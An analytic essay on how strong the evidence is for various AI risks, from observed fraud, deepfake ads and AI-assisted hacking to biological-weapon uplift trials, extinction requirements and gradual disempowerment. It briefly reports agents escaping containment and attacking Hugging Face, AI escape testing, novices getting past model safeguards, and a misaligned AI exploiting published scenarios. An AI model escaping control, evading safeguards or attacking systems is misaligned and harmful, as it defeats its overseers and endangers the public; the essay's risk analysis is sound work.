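
Some experiments are too dangerous to run properly. Researchers could find out under realistic conditions whether an AI can escape onto the internet and survive there only by letting it try. Similarly, Bengio and colleagues point out that testing a model for weapons risks may require asking it to do part of the dangerous work. Uuk and colleagues conclude that responsible researchers may be unable to achieve strong external validity for the most dangerous properties. If so, a missing top grade reflects the limits of testing and is weak evidence about what AI can do.

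Low realism alone doesn't rule out the top grade, as the example showed. But safety often limits a test's coverage as well as its realism. If researchers can't let an agent use real money, deceive real staff or reach real servers, they may have to leave out whole stages of the task. A test rated "caution" on both content and external validity can be graded no higher than "weakly plausible", however capable the agent is. Evidence good enough for a higher grade could then be unavailable until the harm has happened.

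Studies also lag behind new models. Uuk and colleagues were still working on their review in May 2026, but they had stopped looking for studies in August 2025, so the systems in those studies date from mid-2025 or earlier. ABC Color's *El jaqueo de OpenAI a Hugging Face refleja pérdida de control* (2026), citing the findings of a UN scientific panel, reported that OpenAI's agents broke out of their containment and attacked Hugging Face between May and July 2026.

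The delay affects negative results more than positive ones. If a model from 2025 could do something, a model from 2026 very likely can too, but a failure by the older model is only weak evidence that the newer one would fail. A grade of "implausible" should therefore include the date of the models tested. This reasoning applies to abilities and not to habits, because developers may train a bad habit out of a model or introduce a new one.

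Bengio and colleagues call the resulting problem for governments the "evidence dilemma". AI changes faster than evidence about its risks accumulates. A government that acts early may commit to ineffective or harmful rules, but one that waits for conclusive evidence may leave people exposed. The phrase already appears in the first edition, *International AI Safety Report* (2025). *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) quotes that edition's warning that, if AI's abilities improve suddenly, waiting could "even make mitigation impossible".

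The dilemma is worse for some risks than for others. According to Bengio and colleagues, evidence of harm from AI-generated media, for instance, is now robust, while the evidence on risks from future abilities consists of modelling, laboratory studies and theory. If a harm is small and people can recover from it, waiting allows some damage but also produces the strongest kind of evidence, whereas nobody could use that evidence after an existential catastrophe.

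### Harms that nobody has seen

Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025) argue in *Dark Speculation* that when evidence is missing, counting only what has already happened leads people to underestimate how often catastrophes will occur. They divide catastrophes into those that have happened, those that someone has imagined but haven't happened yet, and those that nobody has thought of. An analyst who sticks to the historical record counts only the first group. Carpenter and colleagues link this to what the writer Nassim Taleb calls the Lucretius problem, the tendency to assume that the worst thing in memory is the worst thing that can happen.

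Carpenter and colleagues propose an alternative based on terrorism insurance. The US Terrorism Risk Insurance Program asks insurers to estimate their losses from attacks that have never happened. In one scenario, a car bomb explodes on a particular street corner in Atlanta at 11 in the morning and spreads radioactive caesium about 10 kilometres downwind. For AI, one group would write detailed catastrophe scenarios, and a separate group of underwriters, who price insurance, would estimate how likely each one is and what it would cost. They would then repeat the exercise with new scenarios. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) notes that people who work on AI risk often develop scenarios and estimates separately. AI Frontiers' *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster* proposes that the US government run such an exercise.

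The model behind the argument is a standard one from insurance. Catastrophes of a given kind arrive at random at an average rate of λ per year, and each causes an average loss of ξ, so the expected loss per year is λ × ξ. Someone who relies on the record estimates λ by dividing the number of past events by the number of years, which gives zero for anything that has never happened. Carpenter and colleagues allow that even an analyst who refuses to speculate will pick up some of the imagined risk by chance, and call that share π. Compared with the speculator's estimate, the analyst's is then off by

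(π − 1) × λ × ξ

for each kind of imagined catastrophe. Since π is less than 1, the error is always negative, and it adds up over all the kinds.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that one AI catastrophe happens every 50 years, or 0.02 per year, and that underwriters expect the imagined kinds to add another 0.02. The speculator's total is 0.04, while an analyst who includes only a quarter of the imagined risk gets 0.025. If each catastrophe costs $100 billion on average, the speculator expects to lose $4 billion a year and the analyst $2.5 billion. The analyst also underestimates how widely losses could vary, but doesn't necessarily underestimate how bad a typical catastrophe would be, since the missing ones could be larger or smaller than those on record. The gap between their estimates is greatest at the start and shrinks if the analyst gradually hears about more of the imagined risks.

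The result is weaker than it looks because the model compares the analyst's total with the speculator's, not with the true total. Suppose the imagined catastrophes happen only once in 500 years, a rate of 0.002. The true total is then 0.022, and the analyst's 0.025 is much closer to it than the speculator's 0.04. The mathematics proves only that leaving out part of a sum gives a smaller total, and whether the larger total is better depends on the underwriters.

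Carpenter and colleagues first assume that the underwriters' errors average out, which makes the estimates less precise but not biased. But the events haven't happened, so the estimates can't be corrected against outcomes. Carpenter and colleagues therefore also consider what happens if frightened underwriters exaggerate, since an inflated estimate could lead a regulator to ban something without good reason. The main safeguard in their model is to separate the storytellers from the underwriters, so that the underwriters can judge a horrifying story to be very improbable. This works only if the underwriters are more level-headed than the storytellers, which the model assumes.

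It also assumes that catastrophes occur independently, but real attacks often come in bursts after someone discovers a new technique, and a failed power grid can bring down other systems. Carpenter and colleagues think their main point would still hold in a more realistic model. They worry more about which stories people choose to write, since writers may prefer dramatic or familiar events. They also suggest keeping some scenarios secret, because a misaligned AI might read the published ones and do something that isn't in them.

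For someone sorting risks, speculation is most useful for finding chains that are missing from the list. It does not improve the evidence for any step in them. If underwriters estimate that an imagined attack would happen once in 500 years, that number is still supported by an argument, perhaps with some data about similar events, and not by field data, so the estimate belongs in a separate column from the evidence grade.

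## Harms already on record

Calling a harm "observed" leaves open whether it would have happened without AI and whether the recorded cases show how common it is. The answers vary a lot from harm to harm, and the best-documented harms are not always those in which AI made the most difference.

### Fraud

The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026), which compiles complaints about internet crime, has one of the largest official counts of AI-enabled fraud. People and businesses filed just over a million complaints in 2025, reporting losses of $20.9 billion. Of these complaints, 22,364 mentioned AI and reported losses of $893 million. Criminals cloned the voices of relatives in distress, faked videos of celebrities endorsing investments, and used chatbots to hold thousands of different conversations at once.

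| Type of crime | Complaints mentioning AI | All complaints | AI share of complaints | AI share of losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Investment fraud | 4,356 | 72,984 | 6.0% | 7.3% |
| Romance and confidence scams | 626 | 23,159 | 2.7% | 2.0% |
| Fake technical support | 574 | 47,794 | 1.2% | 0.9% |
| Business email compromise | 135 | 24,768 | 0.5% | 1.0% |
| Ransomware | 16 | 3,611 | 0.4% | 0% |
| All internet crime | 22,364 | 1,008,597 | 2.2% | 4.3% |

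Criminals' use of AI to defraud people is an observed risk, but its size is much less certain because the count depends on what victims noticed. In business email compromise, a criminal poses as a boss or supplier to redirect a payment. Only one in 200 complaints about it mentioned AI, a strangely low share for a crime that consists largely of writing convincing emails. The FBI thinks many victims of investment scams don't realise how far AI was involved. Other victims may wrongly assume that a skilful scam used AI. The AI label is new, so the figures can't show whether AI fraud is growing.

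Even a perfect count of scams involving AI would not show how much money people lost because of AI. Complaints that mentioned AI involved an average loss of about $40,000, almost twice the average for all complaints. Most of that gap arises because a larger share of them concern investment fraud, which causes large losses with or without AI. Among investment frauds, the average loss was about $145,000 where the victim mentioned AI and $118,500 overall. AI may explain the remaining difference by making scams more effective, or better-organized gangs may be more likely to use it.

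Victims lost $7.2 billion to cryptocurrency investment scams, the costliest kind. Most of these scams are run by criminal organizations in Southeast Asia that force trafficked people to do the work. AI probably replaces some of that labour and increases the number of people scammed, but the complaints are not enough to measure either effect.

### Advertisements in the 2026 midterms

Political deepfakes are better documented, because researchers tried to count AI-made ads throughout the campaign for the November 2026 US midterms. They followed news reports, searched for ads with an AI disclaimer, and looked for AI visuals in the ads they were already tracking, according to the Wesleyan Media Project's *Majority of Ads and Spending Are Pro-Republican* (2026).

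Researchers estimate that campaigns and their supporters spent at least $187 million on AI-generated political ads (NHPR, *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere*, 2026). The same researchers had found less than $50,000 in such spending for the 2024 elections (NDTV, *AI-Generated Political Ads Flood US Midterms, Raising Deepfake Concerns*, 2026). Better counting may account for some of the growth, since this line of analysis was new in 2026, but it is unlikely to explain an increase of more than 3,000-fold.

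The $187 million almost certainly understates spending on AI ads and overstates spending on deceptive ones. Only 27% of the ads the researchers had found by October carried an AI disclaimer, so they probably missed others. But Salon's *We've tracked $80M of spending on almost 170 AI-generated political ads* (2026) notes that their list includes ads in which AI only improved the visuals. The list also includes some that nobody would mistake for real footage, such as one in which four left-wing politicians in bronze armour plot to take over Michigan from inside a Trojan horse.

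The ads' effect on votes is unknown. In March, strategists thought the ads were working, and The Straits Times' *AI deepfakes blur reality in 2026 US midterm campaigns* (2026) cited a 2025 study in which deepfakes affected viewers' opinions. After the election, the strategists who spoke to NHPR thought the ads had not moved many voters. More than 90% of the spending had supported Republicans, and many of them lost. One was Ken Paxton, whose campaign made several deepfakes of James Talarico. But these are impressions, and a losing candidate might have lost by more without the ads. Measuring the effect would require comparing similar voters who did and did not see the ads, ideally assigned at random.

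It is also unclear what the campaigns would have done without AI. PolitiFact points out that AI did not play an outsized role in misinformation in 2024, when people mostly relied on older methods such as staged or mislabelled images. The Republican ad in which a fake Talarico reads out his real tweets could have shown the tweets on screen instead, though AI made the attack more lifelike. The political scientist Sarah Kreps warned in The Straits Times that voters may start to dismiss real footage as fake, a subtler harm that counting ads can't measure.

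### Cyberattacks by people using AI

In September 2026 a criminal group called 3AM broke into the network of a group of UK schools and encrypted 37 machines. The security company Bitdefender concluded that a person and an AI agent had shared the work. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *3AM Ransomware Used Human-AI Hybrid Tactics in UK School Estate Compromise* (2026), the main clue was timing. The attacker sent a command, repeated it unchanged 41 seconds later, changed one detail 49 seconds after that, and completely rewrote it for a different tool after another 47 seconds. A person would normally need longer for a rewrite than for a small correction, but a language model can do either in about the same time. But new tasks took minutes to begin, as if a person was choosing them.

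The investigation is good, but its evidence for AI's involvement is the attackers' behaviour, and someone working from prepared scripts might leave a similar trail. It is even harder to tell whether the schools would have avoided the attack without AI. Researchers first saw 3AM's encryption software in February 2023, and Bitdefender could not determine how the attackers first got into the network, so AI may only have saved them some tedious work.

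AI's contribution to an attack is clearer when the attacker is unskilled. kv.by's *ИИ поставил кибератаки на конвейер* (2026) summarises four hacking campaigns that the security company CrowdStrike traced between May and August 2026. In one, an attacker in Indonesia with limited technical ability broke into several government domains, though the attacker sometimes had to step in manually to keep the AI going. AI seems to have made this attacker more capable, but there is no controlled comparison. Amateurs have long been able to download ready-made hacking tools, and nobody knows how far this one would have got with those. CrowdStrike also has a commercial interest in the findings, since it sells protection against such attacks.

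Another attacker in the same report used two AI agents against at least 15 health organizations in Argentina and stole medical records from at least one. This means the first step in the chain for a hospital cyberattack, getting into the network, has been observed. But stolen records don't establish the end point, an outage lasting days, so on this evidence the outage is still an intermediate risk.

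Estimates of how many attacks involve AI differ widely. In a survey by the security company Semperis, 84% of ransomware victims reported that the attackers had used AI, according to CBS News' *AI linked to 84% of ransomware attacks, new report finds* (2026). In the FBI data for 2025, the figure is 0.4%. The two sources cover different years and victims, but that is unlikely to explain such a large gap. A more likely reason is that victims rarely see how an attacker produced an email or a piece of code, so they have to guess. They may well answer yes in a survey about AI but not think to mention it in a police complaint. Neither figure is a good estimate of AI's real share or shows how many attacks would have failed without it.

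(Attacks that AI agents carry out against their operators' wishes are a separate matter, because they bear on whether developers can control AI.)

### Wrongful decisions, chatbots and military targeting

Investigators can sometimes trace the harm from an automated decision directly to the software. In January 2020 Detroit police arrested Robert Williams for a theft he had not committed, after face recognition software wrongly matched his driver's licence photo to security footage of the thief. Without the match, the police would almost certainly never have suspected him, but their failure to check it properly also contributed to the arrest.

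One arrest can't show how often such mistakes happen, or whether they fall more heavily on some groups. Supporting a claim of bias requires records of many decisions, which companies rarely publish. Derek Mobley argues that Workday's hiring software screens out older applicants, and in May 2025 a US federal judge allowed him to pursue the claim on behalf of other people over 40. The judge did not decide whether the software had discriminated. Even if it had discriminated, showing that AI made hiring less fair would require knowing how human recruiters would have treated the same applicants.

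When a chatbot user is harmed, the record of what happened can be unusually complete even though the cause is disputed. In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide that April, sued OpenAI. They submitted long extracts from his conversations with ChatGPT and argued that it had encouraged him. OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused his death. The conversations can establish what ChatGPT wrote, but not what he would have done without it.

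In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that about 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. With more than 800 million weekly users, that is over a million people a week. This gives some idea of how many people could be at risk, but many of them would have been in distress without the chatbot, and some conversations may have helped. The experiments in which warmer chatbots gave worse medical advice are better evidence of cause and effect, though they measured bad answers rather than injuries.

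The evidence on military targeting is the hardest to check. In April 2024 the Israeli magazine +972 reported that Israel's army had used an AI system called Lavender to mark as many as 37,000 Palestinians in Gaza as suspected militants. Its sources, six unnamed intelligence officers, described an error rate of about 10% and checks that sometimes lasted 20 seconds. The army denied using AI to identify terrorists and said the system was a database for cross-referencing intelligence.

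If the officers' account is right, AI-assisted target selection is an observed risk, and it happened on a large scale. It is less clear how many additional deaths it caused. Commanders decided how much checking to require and how many civilian deaths to accept, and they might have chosen targets just as carelessly without the software. Lavender may have made that carelessness possible on a scale that human analysts couldn't have matched, but only the army's own records could show this.

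### What incident databases count

According to Grey and Segerie, the AI Incident Database held more than 1,000 cases by September 2025, including some near misses. The cases range from self-driving car crashes to biased lending and leaks of personal data.

The number of entries in the database doesn't measure the amount of harm, because one entry can describe a single wrongful arrest and another a campaign against thousands of people. In 2025 alone, the FBI received about 20 complaints mentioning AI for every entry the database had ever collected. Both counts can be accurate, because one entry may cover many victims and most frauds never become news.

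The database also misses some kinds of harm more than others. Because it relies heavily on media reports, it is likely to miss harms from private conversations with chatbots, secret military operations, and rejections that job applicants never learn came from software. Slow harms, such as companies hiring fewer beginners, may involve no single event to report. The database doesn't record how often people use AI without trouble, so a rise in recorded incidents could mean that AI has become more dangerous, that more people use it, or that journalists have become more interested.

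### A forecast among the observations

*Humanity in the Age of AI*, published at the end of 2025, sorts AI risks into two levels to determine which deserve attention. Level 1 contains observable risks, including job losses, the amplification of bias and the concentration of power. Level 2 contains speculative risks, including a misaligned superintelligence and AI that repeatedly improves itself. The paper describes Level 1 risks as demonstrable and falsifiable, and Level 2 risks as hypothetical, with no current impact. It also records how close each risk is and how easily people could reduce it.

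Separating evidence from tractability is sensible, and the paper is right that nobody has observed a misaligned superintelligence. But the first entry in its table breaks the paper's own rule by listing a forecast under "current impact". The entry, on job losses, gives the figure "300M+ jobs at risk". However well supported that figure is, it counts jobs that people may lose later.

The paper credits the figure of 300 million to Cazzaniga and colleagues (2024), an International Monetary Fund report best known for estimating that AI will affect almost 40% of jobs worldwide. The figure is better known from a 2023 Goldman Sachs forecast of how much work AI could automate if companies adopted it widely. Both estimates are based on which tasks in each job AI could do or help with. If software does half of an accountant's tasks, the accountant may lose the job, earn more, or take on more clients.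 The estimates are a reason to watch employment, but they don't measure any change that has already happened.

Measured effects are much smaller, and researchers disagree about them. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025), Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen studied records from the largest US payroll company. They found that since late 2022, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen by 13% relative to less exposed occupations, while employment of older workers in the most exposed occupations had held steady. The comparison accounted for how well each company was doing, but other changes that affected these occupations at the same time could still explain part of the fall.

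In Denmark, Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard (2025) linked surveys of 25,000 workers in 11 occupations exposed to chatbots to official records. They found that chatbots had essentially no effect on earnings or hours, and could rule out average effects larger than about 1%.

These two results don't necessarily conflict. A company that stops hiring juniors may leave the pay and hours of its existing staff unchanged, and the Danish study mostly measured pay and hours. Employers' own explanations are weaker evidence, because blaming AI may sound better to investors than admitting to falling sales. The outplacement firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas reported in January 2026 that US employers had cited AI for nearly 55,000 of the roughly 1.2 million job cuts they announced in 2025. All these data come from 2025 or earlier, and models have improved a lot since, so the Danish result in particular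 may no longer hold.

On this evidence, the loss of entry-level jobs in some occupations is an observed risk with a disputed cause. The forecast loss of 300 million jobs is an intermediate risk, because it hasn't happened but wouldn't require superintelligence. The two-level scheme has no intermediate category, which may be why the forecast was listed with the observed risks.

*Humanity in the Age of AI* also argues that people should become more sceptical of a near-term catastrophe because nobody has seen the Level 2 risks after 60 years of speculation. This is weak evidence about harms that only a superintelligence could cause, since nobody would expect to see them before one existed, whether or not the theory behind them was right.

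### What 272 experts expected

Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, asked 272 experts from 37 countries to rate 24 kinds of AI risk, from discrimination to misalignment, on the same scale. They used the Delphi method, in which people answer the same questions over several rounds and see each other's anonymous answers and reasons between rounds. The three rounds ran from September to November 2025, and 214 experts completed them all. Each expert rated severity only for risks in their own field, so the number of raters per risk ranged from 34 to 163.

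For each risk, the experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, over the five years to September 2030. They did this once assuming business as usual and once assuming "pragmatic mitigations", meaning that governments and organizations make cost-effective efforts to reduce the risk. These were the five most severe risks under business as usual:

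| Risk | Mean severity (1–5) | Chance of catastrophe, business as usual | Chance with mitigations | Fit with the three classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% | 12% | An ability that could lead to many end points |
| Competitive dynamics | 3.49 | 16.6% | 7% | A cause of other risks, not an end point |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% | 12% | AI-assisted cyberattacks observed; a million deaths not observed |
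| Power centralization | 3.47 | 18.0% | 11% | Permanent concentration of power is intermediate |
| False information | 3.44 | 12.8% | 5–10% | Observed; a worldwide breakdown of trust is intermediate |

The order of these five means little, because their severity scores differ by only 0.05 points. The experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of catastrophe under business as usual, and even with mitigations none fell below 5%.

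The "catastrophic" level in those ratings covers a very wide range of harm, including more than a million deaths, financial losses above $100 billion, and comparable damage to things like democracy or privacy. Saeri and colleagues first set the financial threshold at $10 billion, then raised it because, by some estimates, current damage was already higher. An expert could therefore expect a financial catastrophe from more of the same fraud and hacking. The top level also includes threats to humanity's existence, so the ratings don't show whether people would recover from the disasters experts expect.

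The probabilities may also be too high. The experts specialise in AI risk and have no track record as forecasters, and people who volunteer for such a survey may be unusually worried. Participants in forecasting tournaments put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2030 at 0.01% to 0.35%, although one tournament counted only disasters that killed at least 800 million people.

The experts' ratings don't match the split between observable and speculative risks. They gave misalignment about a 17% chance of causing a catastrophe, higher than false information, which people encounter every day. The misalignment category includes AI well short of superintelligence, and the experts expected mitigations to cut its chance of causing a catastrophe to 9%. *Humanity in the Age of AI* rates the misalignment of a superintelligence as having "near-zero" tractability and job losses as highly tractable. Yet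 the surveyed experts still gave inequality and unemployment an 11% chance of causing a catastrophe after mitigations. One expert said this was because inequality is deeply entrenched in economic and social systems, and AI may enrich its owners while automating other people's jobs.

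## Risks not yet seen that need no superintelligence

Two of the most serious intermediate risks are a biological attack by people who use AI and a slow loss of human influence over the economy and government. Someone who thinks superintelligence is impossible still has to assess them.

### A biological attack with help from AI

The end point here is an attack in which people use AI to help make and release a disease that kills thousands or more. In February 2026 Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* noted that no AI-enabled biological attack had happened yet. There is also no public evidence of an AI agent starting such a project by itself, according to Homeland Security Newswire's *The Biological Risk of Agentic AI, Pt. 1*. An attack of this kind depends on four premises:

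1. AI gives the attackers real uplift over other available tools.
2. The attackers have enough practical laboratory skill, or AI makes up for what they lack.
3. Someone who could use this help wants to kill large numbers of people.
4. The safeguards fail, both those built into the AI and those outside it.

None of these premises involves a superintelligence, because human attackers supply the motive and do the physical work. The risk is therefore intermediate.

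Researchers have tested the first two premises on volunteers. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026), novices spent eight weeks in a real laboratory on tasks that model parts of making a virus. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026), novices worked on difficult biology problems on a computer. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a small trial the developer ran on its own model, in which novices wrote a plan but did no laboratory work.

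| Trial | Participants | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hong and colleagues | 153 people with almost no laboratory experience | AI and the internet, against the internet only | 5.2% finished the core tasks with AI, 6.6% without |
| Zhang and colleagues | 57 biology novices | Access to AI, against the internet only | 4.16 times more accurate with AI |
| Reflection | A small group of novices | Reflection's Beam, against the rival model Kimi K3 | Not statistically significant |

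In the laboratory trial, 4 of the 77 people with AI finished, compared with 5 of the 76 without it. This is weak evidence that AI doesn't help, because so few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a real effect. If AI had doubled the odds of finishing, a trial like this would have had only about a 36% chance of detecting it. The people with AI got further at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. When Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks, they estimated that AI made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74, which would mean that AI made success less likely, to 2.62. They chose this analysis after the main one, so it deserves less weight.

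Even so, the help was smaller than experts had expected. Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 30 biosecurity experts, 17 virologists and 30 superforecasters (people with unusually accurate forecasting records) to predict the outcome in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*. The forecast was that 27% of participants with AI would finish, compared with 12% of those without it.

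Test scores had encouraged that optimism. METR (2026), an organization that evaluates AI, points out that OpenAI's o3 model had beaten 94% of virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. One explanation for the gap is that laboratory work depends on skills that people learn by watching and practising. Both groups in the trial rated YouTube as more helpful than any AI model. Another is that the AI often gave bad advice. Researchers at RAND, an American research organization, and the non-profit SecureBio found frequent errors when they read the participants' conversations, according to a summary in Homeland Security Newswire. The result may not hold for newer models, since those in the trial all date from mid-2025. A better model could fix the bad advice, though it couldn't give anyone manual skill.

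AI's benefit to novices was much clearer on computer-based problems. Novices with AI beat experts on three of the four sets of problems for which Zhang and colleagues had expert scores. The comparison somewhat favors the novices, because the experts had no AI and only 15 to 30 minutes per question. AI alone often did better than novices using it. On one virology test, leading experts averaged 22%, novices with AI averaged 28%, and the latest models alone scored 55–61%, according to Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*. So uplift could grow as people learn to use AI well, even if the models stayed the same.

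Reflection instead compared its model, Beam, with another AI, Kimi K3. This measures how much danger a new release adds, which helps a company decide whether to publish a model, but it doesn't measure how much AI helps overall. If Kimi K3 already gave a novice substantial help, Beam could add nothing and the danger would remain. A series of models, each slightly more helpful than the one before, could also add up to a large change that no single comparison would detect.

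None of these trials gave AI to trained biologists in a laboratory. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) suggests that people with some university training may gain more than novices, because they can ask better questions and judge the answers. In the laboratory trial, participants with more biology experience gained no more from AI on the one task with enough successes to compare. This is slight evidence against the suggestion, but all the participants were beginners at practical work. AI can also help experts in ways that a trial of novices can't detect. GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* notes that agents can increasingly run specialist biological design tools, which lets experts test far more designs.

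Automation could eventually weaken the premise that a biological attack requires laboratory skill. GPT-5 ran 36,000 experiments through a robotic laboratory and cut the cost of making a protein by 40%, according to Semafor's *AI bioterrorism risk on the rise, warns leading scientist*. An attacker who rented such a laboratory would need less skill, though its owners might notice what the attacker was doing.

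In 2025 OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all strengthened their safeguards because they could no longer rule out that their models would help people with little scientific background develop biological weapons. In Anthropic's own trials, AI gave novices notable help in planning how to acquire such a weapon, and Zhang and colleagues note that this contributed to the company's decision to put Claude Opus 4 under stricter protection. Being unable to rule out such help is a good reason for caution, but it doesn't show that a model can provide it.

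#### Motive and safeguards

Few people both want to commit mass murder and have the skill to do it with a disease. David Manheim, who studies large-scale risks, told Transformer that the first question to ask about terrorism is why there is so little of it. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, worries that AI could supply the skill to people who have only the motive. There may be many malicious people of otherwise average ability, and if AI gave them the skill, one of them might eventually use it. Their number is very uncertain, and uplift trials can't help estimate it, because they recruit volunteers who mean no harm.

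The safeguards inside AI models work only some of the time. Almost 90% of participants surveyed by Zhang and colleagues reported little difficulty getting sensitive biological information despite the safeguards. But Anthropic reported in September 2026 that its systems had blocked a request for help with research that could have made a virus more harmful, according to CityNews' *A look at AI doomsday scenarios* (2026). RAND recommends several layers of protection, including checks on orders for biological materials, as Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA* reports. Checks on orders work whichever AI an attacker used. The United States recently introduced new rules on ordering synthetic DNA.

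#### The many-steps objection

Olvera argues in *AI Can Help Plan a Bioweapon. Building One is Still Hard* that a bioweapon attack needs many difficult steps to succeed in sequence, so help with a few of them may change very little. In Olvera's example, seven steps that each have a 50% chance of success give about a 0.8% chance overall. If AI made one of those steps certain, the overall chance would rise only to about 1.6%.

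The same arithmetic favours the attacker if AI helps with every step. Raising the chance of success at each of the seven steps from 50% to 70%, a 1.4-fold improvement like the one in the laboratory trial's pooled estimate, raises the chance of completing all seven from 0.8% to 8.2%. These probabilities are invented, and real attackers can repeat a step that fails. But the example shows that Olvera's objection is strong if AI helps mainly with planning, and much weaker if it helps a little with every step.

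#### Mass casualties and extinction

Even an attack that killed millions would be very far from human extinction. In 2025 three RAND researchers tried to describe how AI could kill every human. Michael Vermeer, who led the work, explains it in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*. The team hypothesized that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat. They then examined whether AI could cause extinction through nuclear war, disease or climate change, but not whether it would try.

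The team concluded that people would be very hard to wipe out, and that even using all of the world's nuclear weapons would probably leave survivors. A disease that killed 99.99% of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, and Vermeer thinks a few thousand could eventually revive the species. The team still judged extinction plausible through disease, or through extreme heating from gases that trap much more heat than carbon dioxide. But disease alone would not be enough, because some communities would isolate themselves and the AI would have to reach them too.

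The team concluded that an AI would need four things to cause extinction: the goal of doing so, control of the necessary physical systems, the ability to get people's help and hide what it was doing, and the ability to keep going without people. Human attackers with a chatbot clearly lack the fourth. They might start a pandemic, but they would depend on the society it was destroying. By the substitution test, extinction through disease therefore depends on superintelligence, unless a large population of human-level AIs could maintain its own machines and hunt down the survivors. A mass-casualty attack needs none of this and remains an intermediate risk.

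An AI-assisted biological attack would become an observed risk if investigators traced a mass-casualty outbreak to people who had used AI and found from their records that it gave them help they could not have got elsewhere. A foiled plot would be evidence for some of the steps in such an attack, but not for mass casualties. Estimates of the risk should fall if a larger laboratory trial, using current models and including people with laboratory training, found little or no benefit from AI.

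### Sudden and accumulated catastrophes

Humans can lose influence slowly, without an attacker or a particular moment when things go wrong. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) distinguishes two routes to an existential catastrophe. On the "decisive" route, a huge, abrupt event, such as a takeover by a misaligned superintelligence, ends humanity or ruins its future. On the "accumulative" route, many smaller disruptions weaken society over time, until a further shock causes an irreversible collapse.

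The routes also differ in how damage spreads. A superintelligence would be a single source of disruption with access to almost every important system, and each success would make the next one easier. In the accumulative case, many ordinary AI systems cause problems in different parts of society, and these problems make each other worse.

Kasirzadeh illustrates this with a story set in 2040. Deepfakes have destroyed trust in public information, governments use AI to watch their citizens, and automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025. A cyberattack then shuts down power grids on three continents. Markets crash, people riot, false reports make it harder to restore order, and regional conflicts grow into wars. Nothing in the story requires superintelligence, and a few of its elements, including political deepfakes and AI-assisted hacking, already exist in milder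 forms.

In the cyberattack chain, nothing short of superintelligence clearly stops people from rebuilding. Kasirzadeh's story addresses this problem, because the events before the attack leave society too weak to rebuild. She considers the objection that earlier civilizations collapsed without ending humanity, and replies that the modern world is much more tightly connected. Her example is COVID-19, which began in one region and soon disrupted economies everywhere.

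That reply explains why a collapse could spread, but not why it would be permanent. COVID-19 is also an example of recovery, since most economies were growing again within about a year. Tight connections can help recovery, because unaffected regions can send food, equipment and engineers. So the accumulative argument makes a severe worldwide disaster more plausible as an intermediate risk, but provides much less support for the claim that people would never recover.

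The collapse would become an observed risk if there were clear evidence that AI-driven disruptions in several sectors had combined to bring down essential services across much of the world, though this would not prove that the collapse was permanent. The risk would look smaller if societies still recovered quickly from large shocks after years of heavy AI use.

### How institutions could stop needing people

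Human influence could also disappear without a collapse. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that governments and companies serve people partly because people deliberately steer them, by voting or by choosing what to buy, and partly because they need people to do the work. Kulveit and colleagues think it is easy to underestimate how much this need protects people, because nobody has ever seen a society without it.

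In the US, pay for labour has made up about 60% of the economy for over a century, and consumer spending now makes up about 70%. Most production is therefore by people and for people. The argument is that AI could undo this in stages:

1. AI becomes better or cheaper than people at most work, and companies that keep people in charge lose out to companies that don't.
2. Income shifts from workers to the owners of AI, so what ordinary people want has less effect on what companies produce.
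3. Governments collect more of their taxes from AI businesses and less from workers, and have less reason to keep the population educated, healthy and cooperative.
4. AI replaces officials, police and soldiers, who can refuse orders, and makes protests easier to predict and stop.
5. People can no longer change the direction of society by voting, striking or spending.

This can happen without anyone planning it. At each stage, a company or government responds to pressure from competitors, and each AI system may do exactly what its owner asks. Making individual AI systems follow instructions more reliably would therefore not solve the problem. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion and suggests managing much of this risk downstream, through how society adopts AI and makes sure people's needs are met.

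The result would depend on how far the process went. In the milder version, people live well on investments or government payments but have little say in anything important. In the extreme version, AI businesses outbid people for land and energy, and many people can't afford basic necessities even though the economy is growing rapidly.

All of this requires AI that can compete with people at nearly every kind of work, including physical work. That is roughly AGI with good robots, so a loss of influence in one country is an intermediate risk. Permanent loss everywhere is a harder case, because it would have to survive every later attempt to reverse it. An automated police force might stop one uprising, but it's much less clear that it could stop every uprising forever.

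The best evidence for the link between the third and fifth stages comes from "rentier states", whose governments live on income such as oil revenue. These governments can pay for loyalty instead of bargaining with taxpayers, and they tend to be less responsive to citizens. Norway earns a great deal from oil but is still a healthy democracy. It was already a democracy when it found the oil, which suggests that good institutions can survive this change if they are in place first. However, Norway still needs its people to work, so it can't show what would happen if a state needed them for almost nothing.

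Kulveit and colleagues argue that relying on one part of society to keep another in check can move a problem instead of solving it. For example, if companies stopped paying wages, governments could tax AI and give everyone an income. People who once funded the state would then depend on it for money, and they would have to trust it to keep paying because it would no longer depend on them.

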